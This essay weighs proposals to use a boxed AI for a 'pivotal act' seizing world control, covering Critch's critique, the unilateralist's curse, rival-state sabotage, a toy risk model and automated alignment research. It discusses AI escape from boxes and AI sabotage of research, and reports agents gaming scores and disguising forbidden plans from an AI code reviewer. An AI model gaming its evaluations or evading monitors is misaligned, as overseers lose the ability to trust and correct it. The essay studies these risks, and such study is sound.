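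The operators would want to keep a few safeguards for their own sake. Each would be in danger if a colleague had secretly trained the AI to serve that colleague, so they would all have a reason to allow checks for hidden loyalties. They could also design the box to require approval from, for example, five of seven operators for every question. This would protect the operators from one another, but it would do much less to protect the rest of humanity, who would have no say in which questions are approved.

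### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

The operators may sincerely want to save the world. Even so, Critch argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that a plan to shut down everyone else's AGI projects by force does harm long before anyone can carry it out. For him, force includes anything that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples are destroying competitors' data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, flooding the media with AI-written campaigns against them, and threatening to do any of this unless the competitors shut down.

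A laboratory with this plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. These employees will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions in good faith. As the laboratory grows and people come and go, new employees who sound too much like outsiders will make their colleagues wonder who might defect. When the team has a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can shut the team down or defend themselves.

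With a boxed AI, that pressure would fall on the operators, who are supposed to protect everyone by refusing bad plans. People who took the job because they were willing to conquer the world, and who think time is running out, seem poorly suited to refusing them.

Other laboratories would hear of the plan from employees who changed jobs. They would fear for their property and their safety, since an attack on their hardware might accidentally injure someone. They would also have more reason to race, because the winner would gain some control over the future and could put its own theory of AI safety into practice. Critch expects both the fear and the racing to make everyone take more risks.

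He says little about relations between states, where the same fears would be more dangerous because states have armies. A government that learned of a foreign laboratory's plan to disable everyone else's hardware would have to decide whether to act before the laboratory did.

Critch also doesn't think the first team to build AGI must stop other projects by itself just because AGI could cause human extinction and one of those projects will probably cause it eventually if the world lets them continue. He accepts both premises, but expects that the team will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it builds AGI. It can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and who can then help to regulate AI. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* develops this into a plan for many institutions to carry out together. Critch wants humanity to have weapons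 that destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AGI developers to plan to build them. He considers it risky for an AGI even to *prescribe* such an attack, because the AGI might be deceiving people, and boxing it doesn't remove that risk.

### The replies to Critch

Yudkowsky replied that Critch's emergency weapons sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He told Critch to arrange them, and promised to change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch succeeded. He said Critch could instead start with the vastly simpler task of getting gain-of-function research banned. In this research, scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to study them.

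Another commenter said this ought to be the easier ban, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody has a giant economic incentive to make viruses more dangerous. Yet the world still hadn't banned the research, despite plenty of ideas for regulation and frightening demonstrations. With AI, the most important problems are harder to notice and there is far more money involved. Yudkowsky had made a related point to Tallinn the year before, that COVID-19 had killed 600,000 Americans and their institutions had changed very little in response.

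One reply pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Gain-of-function research threatens individuals much more than governments, whereas an AI that could visibly overthrow a government threatens the state itself. Someone else answered that COVID-19 had also put a lot of strain on the United States and China. Still, governments would probably take an AI that makes a takeover possible more seriously than a laboratory virus. They might negotiate a ban or just seize the AI.

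The commenter who explained the comparison also complained that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without weighing them against the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. An opponent of unilateral acts has to show either that such an act is so bad that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for one wouldn't reduce that risk much more than aiming for a joint effort. Critch answered that a pivotal act can't happen without preparations, and that people who judge the act alone forget the fear and panic those preparations would cause in other laboratories. The commenter replied that the comparison still mattered most, and thought that aiming to act alone makes success more likely "by multiple orders of magnitude", even after accounting for everyone else's reactions.

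If acting alone is 100 times more likely to succeed, as the commenter estimates, then governments have at most a 1% chance of succeeding together. Few people can be confident that the chance is that low. Another participant found something odd in how people relate to "everyone else's ideas seeming more impossible than mine own".

According to a comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the underlying disagreement between Yudkowsky and Critch may be about whether politicians would now consider any practical route to safety. If they wouldn't, Critch's joint effort is as far-fetched as a takeover, though presumably less violent.

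A more moderate defender didn't want anyone to found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but thought that a good person who happens to have an AI capable of one should use it. Such a person can infer that regulation has failed, since it didn't stop them, and that other groups must be close to having one too. The defender thought this norm wouldn't necessarily speed up a race, because people who want power will seize it whatever the norm, and good people should be just as happy for another good person to act. The defender worried that somebody might rush into a pivotal act before making sure their AI was aligned, but thought they could weigh the pros and cons in the normal way, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to be systematically biased when doing so.

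### Why the most optimistic group acts

The *unilateralist's curse*, described by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, is a reason to expect bad decisions even if no individual team is biased.

Suppose five groups could each take over the world. A takeover would lower humanity's chance of survival by 5 percentage points, but nobody knows this, so each group makes its own estimate. They estimate the change at −14, −9, −6, −2 and +6 points. The average is exactly right, and four groups correctly decide to do nothing, but the fifth takes over the world because it thinks this will raise humanity's chance of survival.

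The more groups there are, the more likely it is that at least one will wrongly conclude that a takeover would help. If each has a 10% chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is about 41% for five groups (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% for ten. These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. Groups that have all read the same arguments will tend to make the same mistake, which brings the risk back toward 10%.

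If the five groups agreed to act only when a majority was in favour, the chance of a mistaken takeover would fall from 41% to under 1%. If a takeover was a good idea, and each group had a 90% chance of seeing this, a majority would still approve it 99% of the time. Even without a vote, a group that favours a takeover should ask why others who could have acted didn't, and treat their restraint as evidence against it.

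This advice is less useful in Yudkowsky's scenario, where the first group to build AGI may have no one else in the same position to consult. The curse also applies to the decision whether an AI is safe to make more powerful. Several groups will each make that decision about their own AI, and the most optimistic one may kill everybody. People propose pivotal acts because they don't trust every group to decide correctly. The curse is therefore a reason both to distrust a lone conqueror and to want someone to stop the other AI projects.

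### Sabotage by rival states

Other countries might not wait to see whether the operators had judged correctly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A project to build superintelligence threatens other states because its builders might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dictate terms. A good box deals with only the first threat, and it may make the second worse by letting the builders safely use a more capable AI.

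The sabotage might start with covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar escalation and says that such a standoff may come about by default. States have often sabotaged their rivals' military technology, and people have contemplated much worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a staunch pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place and both countries got the bomb, which shows that governments don't always stop a rival, even when they are frightened and know what it is building.

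They may be less patient if AI makes a small lead grow. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the one that is a year ahead stays ahead by the same proportion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that the lead widens if growth keeps accelerating fast enough. Suppose an economy's output after t years is 1/(10 − t), and a rival follows the same curve one year behind. The leader starts out 10% ahead. After nine years it has twice the rival's output, and six months later it has three times as much. No real economy could follow this formula for long, since output would become infinite after ten years. But a rival that expected anything like it would want to attack early.

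Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will deter anyone from trying to dominate the world, so that no sabotage is needed. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes, this requires every side to be able to see its rivals' projects and to damage them, though governments could work on improving both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the question of how vulnerable large, well-funded projects with state backing would be to cyberattack. According to the paper, if these projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could only threaten to bomb them, which would be dangerously unstable.

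Governments would also need to know what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call setting these thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no purely technical solution. States deciding whether to attack would face the unilateralist's curse as well. If five states each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance, there is again a 41% chance that at least one attacks it.

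### Why a boxed project is a good target

A box would probably push rivals toward the physical attacks that *Against racing to AGI* warns about. A properly isolated AI has no network connection, so rivals couldn't hack it from a distance. They would have to recruit someone inside or bomb the building. Bombing might work well, because the operators couldn't easily keep spare copies of the AI around the world. Each copy would need its own box and guards, and would give the AI another chance to escape.

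Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar criticism of a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence in a desert compound. The project would be hard to keep secret, because satellites could easily spot the compound and a large fraction of the top researchers it needs are Chinese nationals. China wouldn't sit idle until the United States was ready to dictate terms. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend placing AI facilities far from cities, which would save lives in an attack but might make governments more willing to launch one.

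If rivals destroyed the box, the operators would still have any answers the AI had already given them. If the AI had finished a weapon design last month, an attack today would come too late. Rivals would therefore want to strike early, when they knew least about the project's purpose.

The operators' own government might act first. One commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thought the nearest state would immediately seize any group that revealed it had AGI. Police with a search warrant could do this much more easily than a foreign army. People the builders hadn't chosen would then control the boxed AI, and they might well be tempted to use it.

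The operators could try to hide the project. They might pass off a stock-picking AI as an ordinary hedge fund for a while, though they couldn't disguise a uranium plant that way. But secrecy makes mistakes more likely, because outsiders can't check the box or the plan for flaws, and the operators can't ask other groups whether a takeover seems wise. *Re: Attempted Gears Analysis* adds that when nobody outside can see who is making progress, leadership and resources go to skilled politicians instead of the best scientists. The people in charge of the AI might therefore be those best at getting power. Rivals who discovered the project late would have time only for drastic measures.

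Openness would reduce these risks, but it would also make a takeover nearly impossible. Inspectors who could reassure other countries that the AI would stay in its box would also tell them what the operators planned to do with it.

### Whether an emergency could justify a takeover

The best defence of a takeover is that it is an emergency measure. Most people think it is acceptable to break down a neighbour's door to put out a fire. If everyone is about to die and there isn't time to ask permission, the operators could claim the same excuse for a much larger intrusion.

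In the discussion of Critch's post, a critic compared pivotal acts to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. A defender preferred to compare them to releasing a harmless virus that makes everybody immune to all other viruses. The defender considered it obviously right to release that virus without permission, because governments would take at least ten years to approve it and people would keep dying of viruses in the meantime. The defender suspected that most people object to pivotal acts because such acts sound like something a villain would do.

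This is a good argument against always waiting for permission, but it doesn't fit a takeover very well. People are as free after the second virus is released as they were before, and they can put whoever released it on trial. After a takeover, they can't put the new rulers on trial, because nobody is able to resist them. In that respect, a takeover is closer to the critic's virus.

Defending a pivotal act as a response to an emergency also depends on the operators being right about what would happen without it. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Yudkowsky's limit for a pivotal act is far higher, at just under a 50% chance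 of killing more than a billion people. But he expects nearly everyone to die if nobody acts, whereas everyone would have lived if Compton had cancelled the test. The operators would also be imposing the risk on billions of people who might not agree.

In a crisis, the consuls of the Roman Republic could legally appoint a dictator, who had a particular task and was supposed to step down within six months. This worked for a long time, mainly because other people chose the dictator and still had offices and soldiers when his term ended. It stopped working when Sulla and then Julius Caesar, who had both won civil wars, took the title without the time limit. The operators of a boxed AI would be much more like Caesar, since they would have appointed themselves and defeated everyone who could remove them.

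The people in control could try to limit their own power by dividing control of the weapons and the inspectors among several countries and announcing in advance when they would step down. A fixed date would be the clearest promise, but they need to hold rivals back until somebody solves alignment, and nobody knows how long that will take. If they promise to leave once alignment is solved, someone has to decide whether it has been. If they make that decision themselves, they could always find another reason for caution, and they might sincerely believe it. An independent panel would be better if it could force them to leave, but a panel with that much power could also end the takeover too early.

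### Permanent rule compared with extinction

If the rulers didn't step down, they might stay in power for a very long time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". Dictatorships have often ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides or a foreign country won a war. Loyal machines wouldn't change sides, and could keep enforcing a dead ruler's orders. AI could watch everybody for signs of revolt, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

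*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either outcome has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The operators of a boxed AI would at first rule through human soldiers and inspectors, who could turn against them. To make their rule permanent, they would need to use more capable AI, the technology they took over the world to suppress. These obstacles make permanent rule less likely, but they also make the regime less likely to survive until somebody solves alignment.

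Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how bad permanent rule would be. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and a good future has a value of 100, and that without a takeover humanity has a 10% chance of a good future and otherwise goes extinct. Suppose also that a successful takeover is certain to prevent extinction, and that the rulers are equally likely to keep power forever or to give it up and leave people with a good future. If permanent rule has a value of r, the takeover has an expected value of 50 + r/2, compared with 10 for doing nothing. The takeover is better if r is above −80, so it can be better even if permanent rule is worse than extinction. But if humanity has a 60% chance of a good future without a takeover, r has to be above 20, so permanent rule must be clearly better than extinction. Both calculations overstate the value of a takeover, because they ignore the people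 who die in the war and the attempts that fail.

There are good arguments for a fairly high r. Most people who have ever lived had little say in who ruled them, and presumably most still preferred to be alive. People living under a dictatorship might also find a way to end it that nobody has thought of, while extinction would leave no one to try.

The value of r could be very low because a ruler with no rivals and complete surveillance could be crueller than any in history, to more people and for far longer. Even a small chance of such cruelty can lower r a lot. If 95% of possible permanent rulers would be tolerable, with a value of 50, and the other 5% horrific, with a value of −3,000, the average is about −100. The takeover would then be worse than doing nothing, even if doing nothing had only a 10% chance of leading to a good future. The estimate therefore depends heavily on who the operators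 are and who might take the box from them.

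## Is a boxed AI better than the other options?

Premise 4 is that building and using the boxed AI is less dangerous than building an AI that designs nanotechnology and can unbox itself. Even if that's true, the operators might still do better to build neither AI, or to build the boxed one and never use it to go to war.

A boxed AI isn't worth building just because it would be safer than some alternative. It might even be safe enough by some fixed standard, such as Yudkowsky's limit of a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but building it would still be a mistake if the world had better prospects without it.

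### A toy model

The numbers in this model are made up only to show how the comparison works. Suppose the operators have a 90% chance of keeping the AI in its box, a 90% chance of avoiding a harmful output, and an 80% chance of avoiding both misuse and a ruinous war. If these chances are independent, their chance of avoiding every disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648.

Let s be the chance that the takeover then does its job and secures a good future. If it doesn't, the world is back where it started, with a 30% chance of a good future and no pivotal act. The overall chance of a good future is

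0.648 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.3)

Suppose also that the unboxed AI would give a 20% chance.

| Option | s = 0.3 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed AI, for a takeover | 33% | 29% |
| Unboxed AI | 20% | 20% |
| Neither | 30% | 30% |

The boxed AI is better than the unboxed one in both columns, so premise 4 is true in both. But when s is 0.2, building the boxed AI is slightly worse than building neither. The chance of a disaster is about 35%, so the boxed AI would also pass Yudkowsky's test, even if every disaster killed billions.

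The takeover needs s to be at least 23% to beat doing neither. That threshold depends heavily on the chance of a good future without a pivotal act. If that chance were 10%, a takeover would be worth attempting with s as low as 6%. If it were 60%, s would have to be above 81%, and if it were over 65%, a takeover wouldn't justify the other risks even if s were 100%. People who agree about the box may therefore still disagree about the proposal, because they disagree about how likely a good future is without a pivotal act.

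Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the disasters are independent, but a project careless enough to let its AI escape is probably careless enough to start a war by accident. The chance of avoiding all the disasters is 65% if they are independent, 80% if they overlap as much as possible, and 60% if they never overlap. When s is 0.2, the chance of a good future is 35% with the most overlap and 26% with none, so dependence alone can determine whether the takeover beats doing neither.

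A more capable AI would raise s by making the takeover more likely to work, but it would also be harder to confine and its outputs would be harder to check. Suppose the operators raise s from 0.2 to 0.3, while their chance of avoiding an escape and their chance of avoiding a harmful output each fall from 90% to 85%. The chance of a good future rises by only about one percentage point and is still below 30%.

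A failed takeover probably wouldn't return the world to its earlier state. Other governments would be frightened and better armed, and would have more reason to race. If the chance of a good future after a failure were 20% instead of 30%, using the boxed AI would be worse than doing neither, even when s is 0.3.

### Using the same AI for alignment research

In the model, doing neither is also one option with a fixed chance of success, but people could improve that chance in several ways. For example, they could build the same boxed AI and have it work on alignment, which the commenter allows for in the opening remarks.

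This would remove most of the risk of war. If we drop that factor from the model, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the research needs only a 10% chance of success to beat doing nothing. This slightly understates the risk, since somebody could still steal or misuse the AI. The research would also have to produce an alignment method cheap and convincing enough for nearly everyone to adopt, because a method that only careful groups use won't stop a careless group from killing everybody.

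In his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo said he was less pessimistic partly because he expected AIs to eventually do most of the work on alignment. He suggested discussing faster progress on alignment as a pivotal act. He thought that alignment research needs less of the long-term, large-scale motivation that makes an AI dangerous.

Yudkowsky considered this more dangerous than nanoengineering because it involves AI code and human psychology. He thought that if developers could align an AI well enough to do this safely, they should first use that AI for another pivotal act that needed less alignment. He called having an AI build a friendly AI a chicken-and-egg problem because the first AI would already have to be fully aligned.

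Ngo thought of alignment as a particularly hard scientific problem, and hoped that an AI doing science might be nearly as safe as one proving theorems. Yudkowsky disagreed, partly because a small program can check a proof, but people have to judge a scientific answer. He added that a scientific AI has to form hypotheses about the real world and may also have to plan experiments, which means looking for actions that will have particular effects. He agreed that an AI that only studied data it hadn't helped collect might be less dangerous than one that planned experiments, but he couldn't see a pivotal use for it.

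His objection is strongest against an AI that solves the whole problem by itself. Ngo suggested only that AIs should make progress faster than people can, and an AI could do that by running many small experiments while people interpreted the results.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends something like this in an April 2025 essay. His goal is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP, and it would help them finish sooner. It might also succeed where people working alone would fail.

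Carlsmith expects that an AI able to escape human control could also do this research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for its own purposes. If so, the commenter's level-two AI could probably do it, though that AI is much harder to box. The stock-picker is the easiest to box, but it knows only about prices and warheads, so it couldn't do the research and has few uses besides the takeover.

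Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating the research safely, but he lists many ways to fail. The AI might sabotage the work or deliberately do it badly. There are few experts to learn from and few examples of good alignment research. Developers might not devote enough money, staff and computing power to it, or might run out of time. He is most hopeful about research that people can test by experiment or formal proof, and less hopeful about conceptual questions that they can only think about. Even with an alignment MVP, he thinks it is extremely important to hold back more capable AI during this work.

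### What automated researchers have done

There is now some evidence about how well AIs do this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and obeying harmful requests that use a trick to get past safety training. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour and receive a score. It could then see and build on what the other agents had tried.

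The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that the method closed. For example, a model that went from 40% honest to 91% honest would score 85%, because it closed 51 of the 60 points. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception and human researchers closed 20%. For all ten faults, the agents' leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

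The comparison with people favors the agents. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it would look good partly by luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, against $150 for a person, and on average they needed 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

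Another experiment was closer to what people would want from a boxed AI. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which is a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had found a set of 2,400 examples that brought the early version's score on an automated test of the ten faults to 65%. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the test covered only the faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

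These results are useful, but they concern faults that people already know how to measure. An agent can't gradually improve its score on a fault that nobody has a test for, and a tendency to seize power when the opportunity arises would be very hard to test for. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the fixes would survive a lot of further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that reviewed their code. None of this affected the main results. But the researchers point out that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. A misaligned AI in a box might try much harder.

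The agents weren't in a strict box, since they could search the web and their code ran on real hardware. But taking away their internet access made no detectable difference in a trial on one of the faults. Taking away the survey of earlier research reduced the share of the gap they closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so this is weak evidence that a boxed AI could do similar work from a library its operators had copied for it, if they were willing to run its training code on an isolated machine.

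### How the research could mislead people

Even an AI with no hidden goals could do harm this way. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at AISI, 2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe. Individual experiments could contain errors that nobody notices, because AIs trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to catch. People could also make mistakes when they combine many sound experiments into one judgment.

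Combining results is risky because they may share a flaw. Suppose ten different tests each have a 20% chance of missing a misaligned AI. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if there is a 1% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and are worthless, the chance that they all miss it is at least 1%, about 100,000 times higher. AIs with the same training are likely to make the same assumptions, and they can produce far more research than people could check for hidden connections.

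Bowkis and colleagues accept that human research has similar faults. Physicists believed in the luminiferous ether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to give it up. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a similar mistake if it leads them to release a misaligned superintelligence.

This is a serious objection to relying on automated research, but it doesn't make a takeover a better option. Whoever took over the world would still need someone to solve alignment before they could safely give up control. If their boxed AI could do most of that research quickly and well, they might not need the takeover. If it couldn't help at all, people would have to do the research themselves while the regime held back everyone else's AI development, perhaps for decades. Using the AI for both takeover and research makes the most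 sense if it can help with alignment but is too slow to finish before a rival builds a lethal AI, though even then a treaty could provide the extra time.

### Ngo's two political acts

Ngo suggested two other pivotal acts, both of which would work by changing what governments do. The first is to monitor every potential AGI project so closely that the United States and China could build AGI together without either worrying that the other was secretly racing ahead. The second is to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs of the danger compelling enough to frighten the most important decision-makers into slowing things down.

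Yudkowsky thought monitoring strong enough to work was politically impossible, and that any monitoring governments accepted would fail once knowledge of how to build AGI had spread. He also didn't see what the AI would contribute, since people could start monitoring right away if monitoring could save the world. He asked readers not to try, though, because he thought it would backfire badly.

A boxed AI might help here by designing the devices each country would need to show what its chips were doing without revealing its other secrets. Each country would also have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the devices. Engineers from both countries could take such a device apart and test it before anyone relied on it, so its design is a much better thing to ask of a boxed AI than a war plan that only the AI's operators may see. The design might remove one of the governments' reasons for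 refusing to sign an agreement, though they would still need a reason to sign.

Yudkowsky responded to the second suggestion by saying that an AI able to produce sufficiently compelling arguments would be practising superhuman manipulation, which he considered just about the worst skill to try to align. This is a good reason not to let a boxed AI write speeches for its operators to give to presidents. But Ngo had also mentioned demonstrations and proofs, which Yudkowsky didn't address. If an AI designs an experiment in which a certain kind of training reliably produces a deceptive model, other laboratories can repeat it, and officials would then be relying on the laboratories' results rather than the AI's eloquence.

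Carlsmith makes the related point that even if automated research never solves alignment, it could produce evidence that the problem is too hard to solve in the time available, which might persuade people to stop. Ngo didn't pursue either suggestion. He said that he and Yudkowsky probably disagreed about geopolitics, and that they were both better at discussing how minds work.

### Not building the AI

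Yudkowsky now publicly argues for a treaty. He and Nate Soares call for an international ban on developing superintelligence in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments would monitor all large collections of AI chips and, as a last resort, use force against anyone who broke the ban. Later that year, researchers at MIRI, where both work, published a draft of such an agreement, which the United States and China would lead.

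Yudkowsky may support a treaty because he thinks the alternatives are worse, rather than because he has become optimistic about treaties. He objected that governments wouldn't accept enough of Ngo's monitoring plan for it to work, and the same is true of the treaty he supports. Limiting chips answers part of the objection, because knowing how to build an AGI is of little use without the hardware to run it. But if algorithms keep improving, governments will have to agree to stricter limits every few years.

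In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a less drastic measure than banning all advanced AI. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and argues that people should build AIs that lack at least one of the three. He calls these "Tool AI" and thinks they could still transform medicine, science and education. To prevent the full combination, governments would put hard limits on the computing power used to train and run an AI, with some of the enforcement built into the chips. Developers who combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, while those who made more limited systems would have some protection from lawsuits. The most dangerous systems would also need strong guarantees of safety before anyone built them.

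The stock-picker from the original thread would count as Tool AI on this definition because, however brilliant it may be, it isn't general and doesn't act by itself. Aguirre considers the risks of such tools governable, like those of other powerful technologies. That is plausible for most of them, but not obviously for one that lets its owner conquer the world. His rules would therefore have to depend on what an AI is for as well as how autonomous and general it is. His limits on computing power might happen to rule out the stock-picker, but a narrow AI may not need much.

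Nobody has agreed to the treaty or to Aguirre's limits on computing power. The most prominent calls for restraint in 2026 have been milder. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this commitment, and agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Evaluators can warn people about a dangerous AI, but they don't stop a rival from building one, so this commitment falls far short of what a pivotal act would have to achieve.

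Such efforts can affect the comparison even if they fall well short of a treaty. In the toy model, if they raised the chance of a good future without a takeover from 30% to 40%, the takeover would be worth attempting only if s were at least 36%, instead of 23%. The takeover project would also make the efforts less likely to succeed, because no government would honour an agreement with people it suspected of planning to conquer it.

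### Whether anyone still defends pivotal acts

Hardly anyone now argues publicly that an AI company should plan a pivotal act by itself. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch was already thankful that no successful AGI laboratory seemed to be planning one alone. The idea's best-known advocate has since called for a treaty in a book. If automated research can't solve alignment, Carlsmith mainly suggests enhancing people's own abilities, for example by uploading them, or never building superintelligence.

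Public silence is weak evidence about what people privately believe, especially when the belief is that somebody should take over the world. People could still agree with the moderate defender who answered Critch in 2022, and think that a good person who already had a suitable AI should use it, without having had occasion to say so.

Yudkowsky and Soares still accept the reasoning behind pivotal acts, that somebody has to stop everyone from building a lethal AI, but they now want governments to do it by agreement. Ngo had doubts about the reasoning as well as the acts. He said during the debate that the pivotal-act framework "builds in doom by default", because it assumes that the world will end unless someone does something extraordinary. Yudkowsky thought that many people were optimistic only because they imagined saving the world with some less dangerous use of AGI, and he called this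 a major point of disagreement.
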